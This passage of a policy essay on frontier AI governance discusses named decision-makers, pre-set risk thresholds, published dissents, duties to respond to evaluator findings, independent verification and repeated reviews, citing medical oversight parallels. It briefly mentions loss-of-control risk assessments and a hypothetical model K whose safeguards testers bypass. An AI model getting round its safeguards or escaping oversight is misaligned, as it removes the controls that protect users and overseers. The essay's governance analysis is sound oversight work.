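The case for a named decider rests more on common sense than on measured results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. If no decider is named, nobody knows whom to question after an accident. But a signature alone proves little, as the Nimrod case showed, so the signed statement should explain how the decider dealt with the main objections.

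There is better evidence for fixing thresholds in advance, although much of it comes from the medical studies of undeclared changes to trial outcomes. AI companies have done little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the median overall score was 18%. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so the standard was demanding. The paper also criticised wording that left companies a lot of discretion. Still, a company's own threshold can affect what it does, as OpenAI's slowdown of Astra showed.

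Published dissents help outsiders identify the main point of disagreement, as the conflicting FDA reviews of aducanumab did, but they don't stop a decision. They also depend on the reviewer's right to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by evaluators working inside companies, warns that developers and evaluators may disagree about what to include in a public summary. If the contract has an exit clause, the developer can keep adverse findings from the public, who may learn only that a review took place. Before starting work, a reviewer should therefore secure the right to publish a dissent.

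The Belfer figures are the best evidence that AI companies need a duty to respond, though they don't show that such a duty would make models safer. Medical journals had no duty to respond and published fewer than half of the letters they received about undeclared outcome changes. The Belfer paper compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal rules for response, repair and follow-up could make AI companies more consistent.

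*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure that would also catch fixes that don't work. The company would send its actions and its reasons for them to the outside verifier and to a body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system to check that the fix works in real use and hasn't caused related problems. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material. A company could then describe a sensitive fix to people able to check it, without publishing the flaw. To keep the work manageable, the duty could apply only to findings above a preset severity level, as in the Belfer study.

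Regular reviews are possible. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one risk assessment from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. These had different subjects, so readers can't simply compare their conclusions to see whether the risk grew. To show that, reviewers have to return to the same questions. The deadline for a review also matters. Biogen, for example, dropped the drug aducanumab years before its follow-up trial was due.

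K's developer should also reopen the decision before the deadline if it retrains K, gives K new tools or learns the answer to a crux. If testers bypassed K's safeguards two months after its release, Ruth and Omar would then both withhold it. The chief safety officer could still keep K available, but would have to sign a new statement explaining why.
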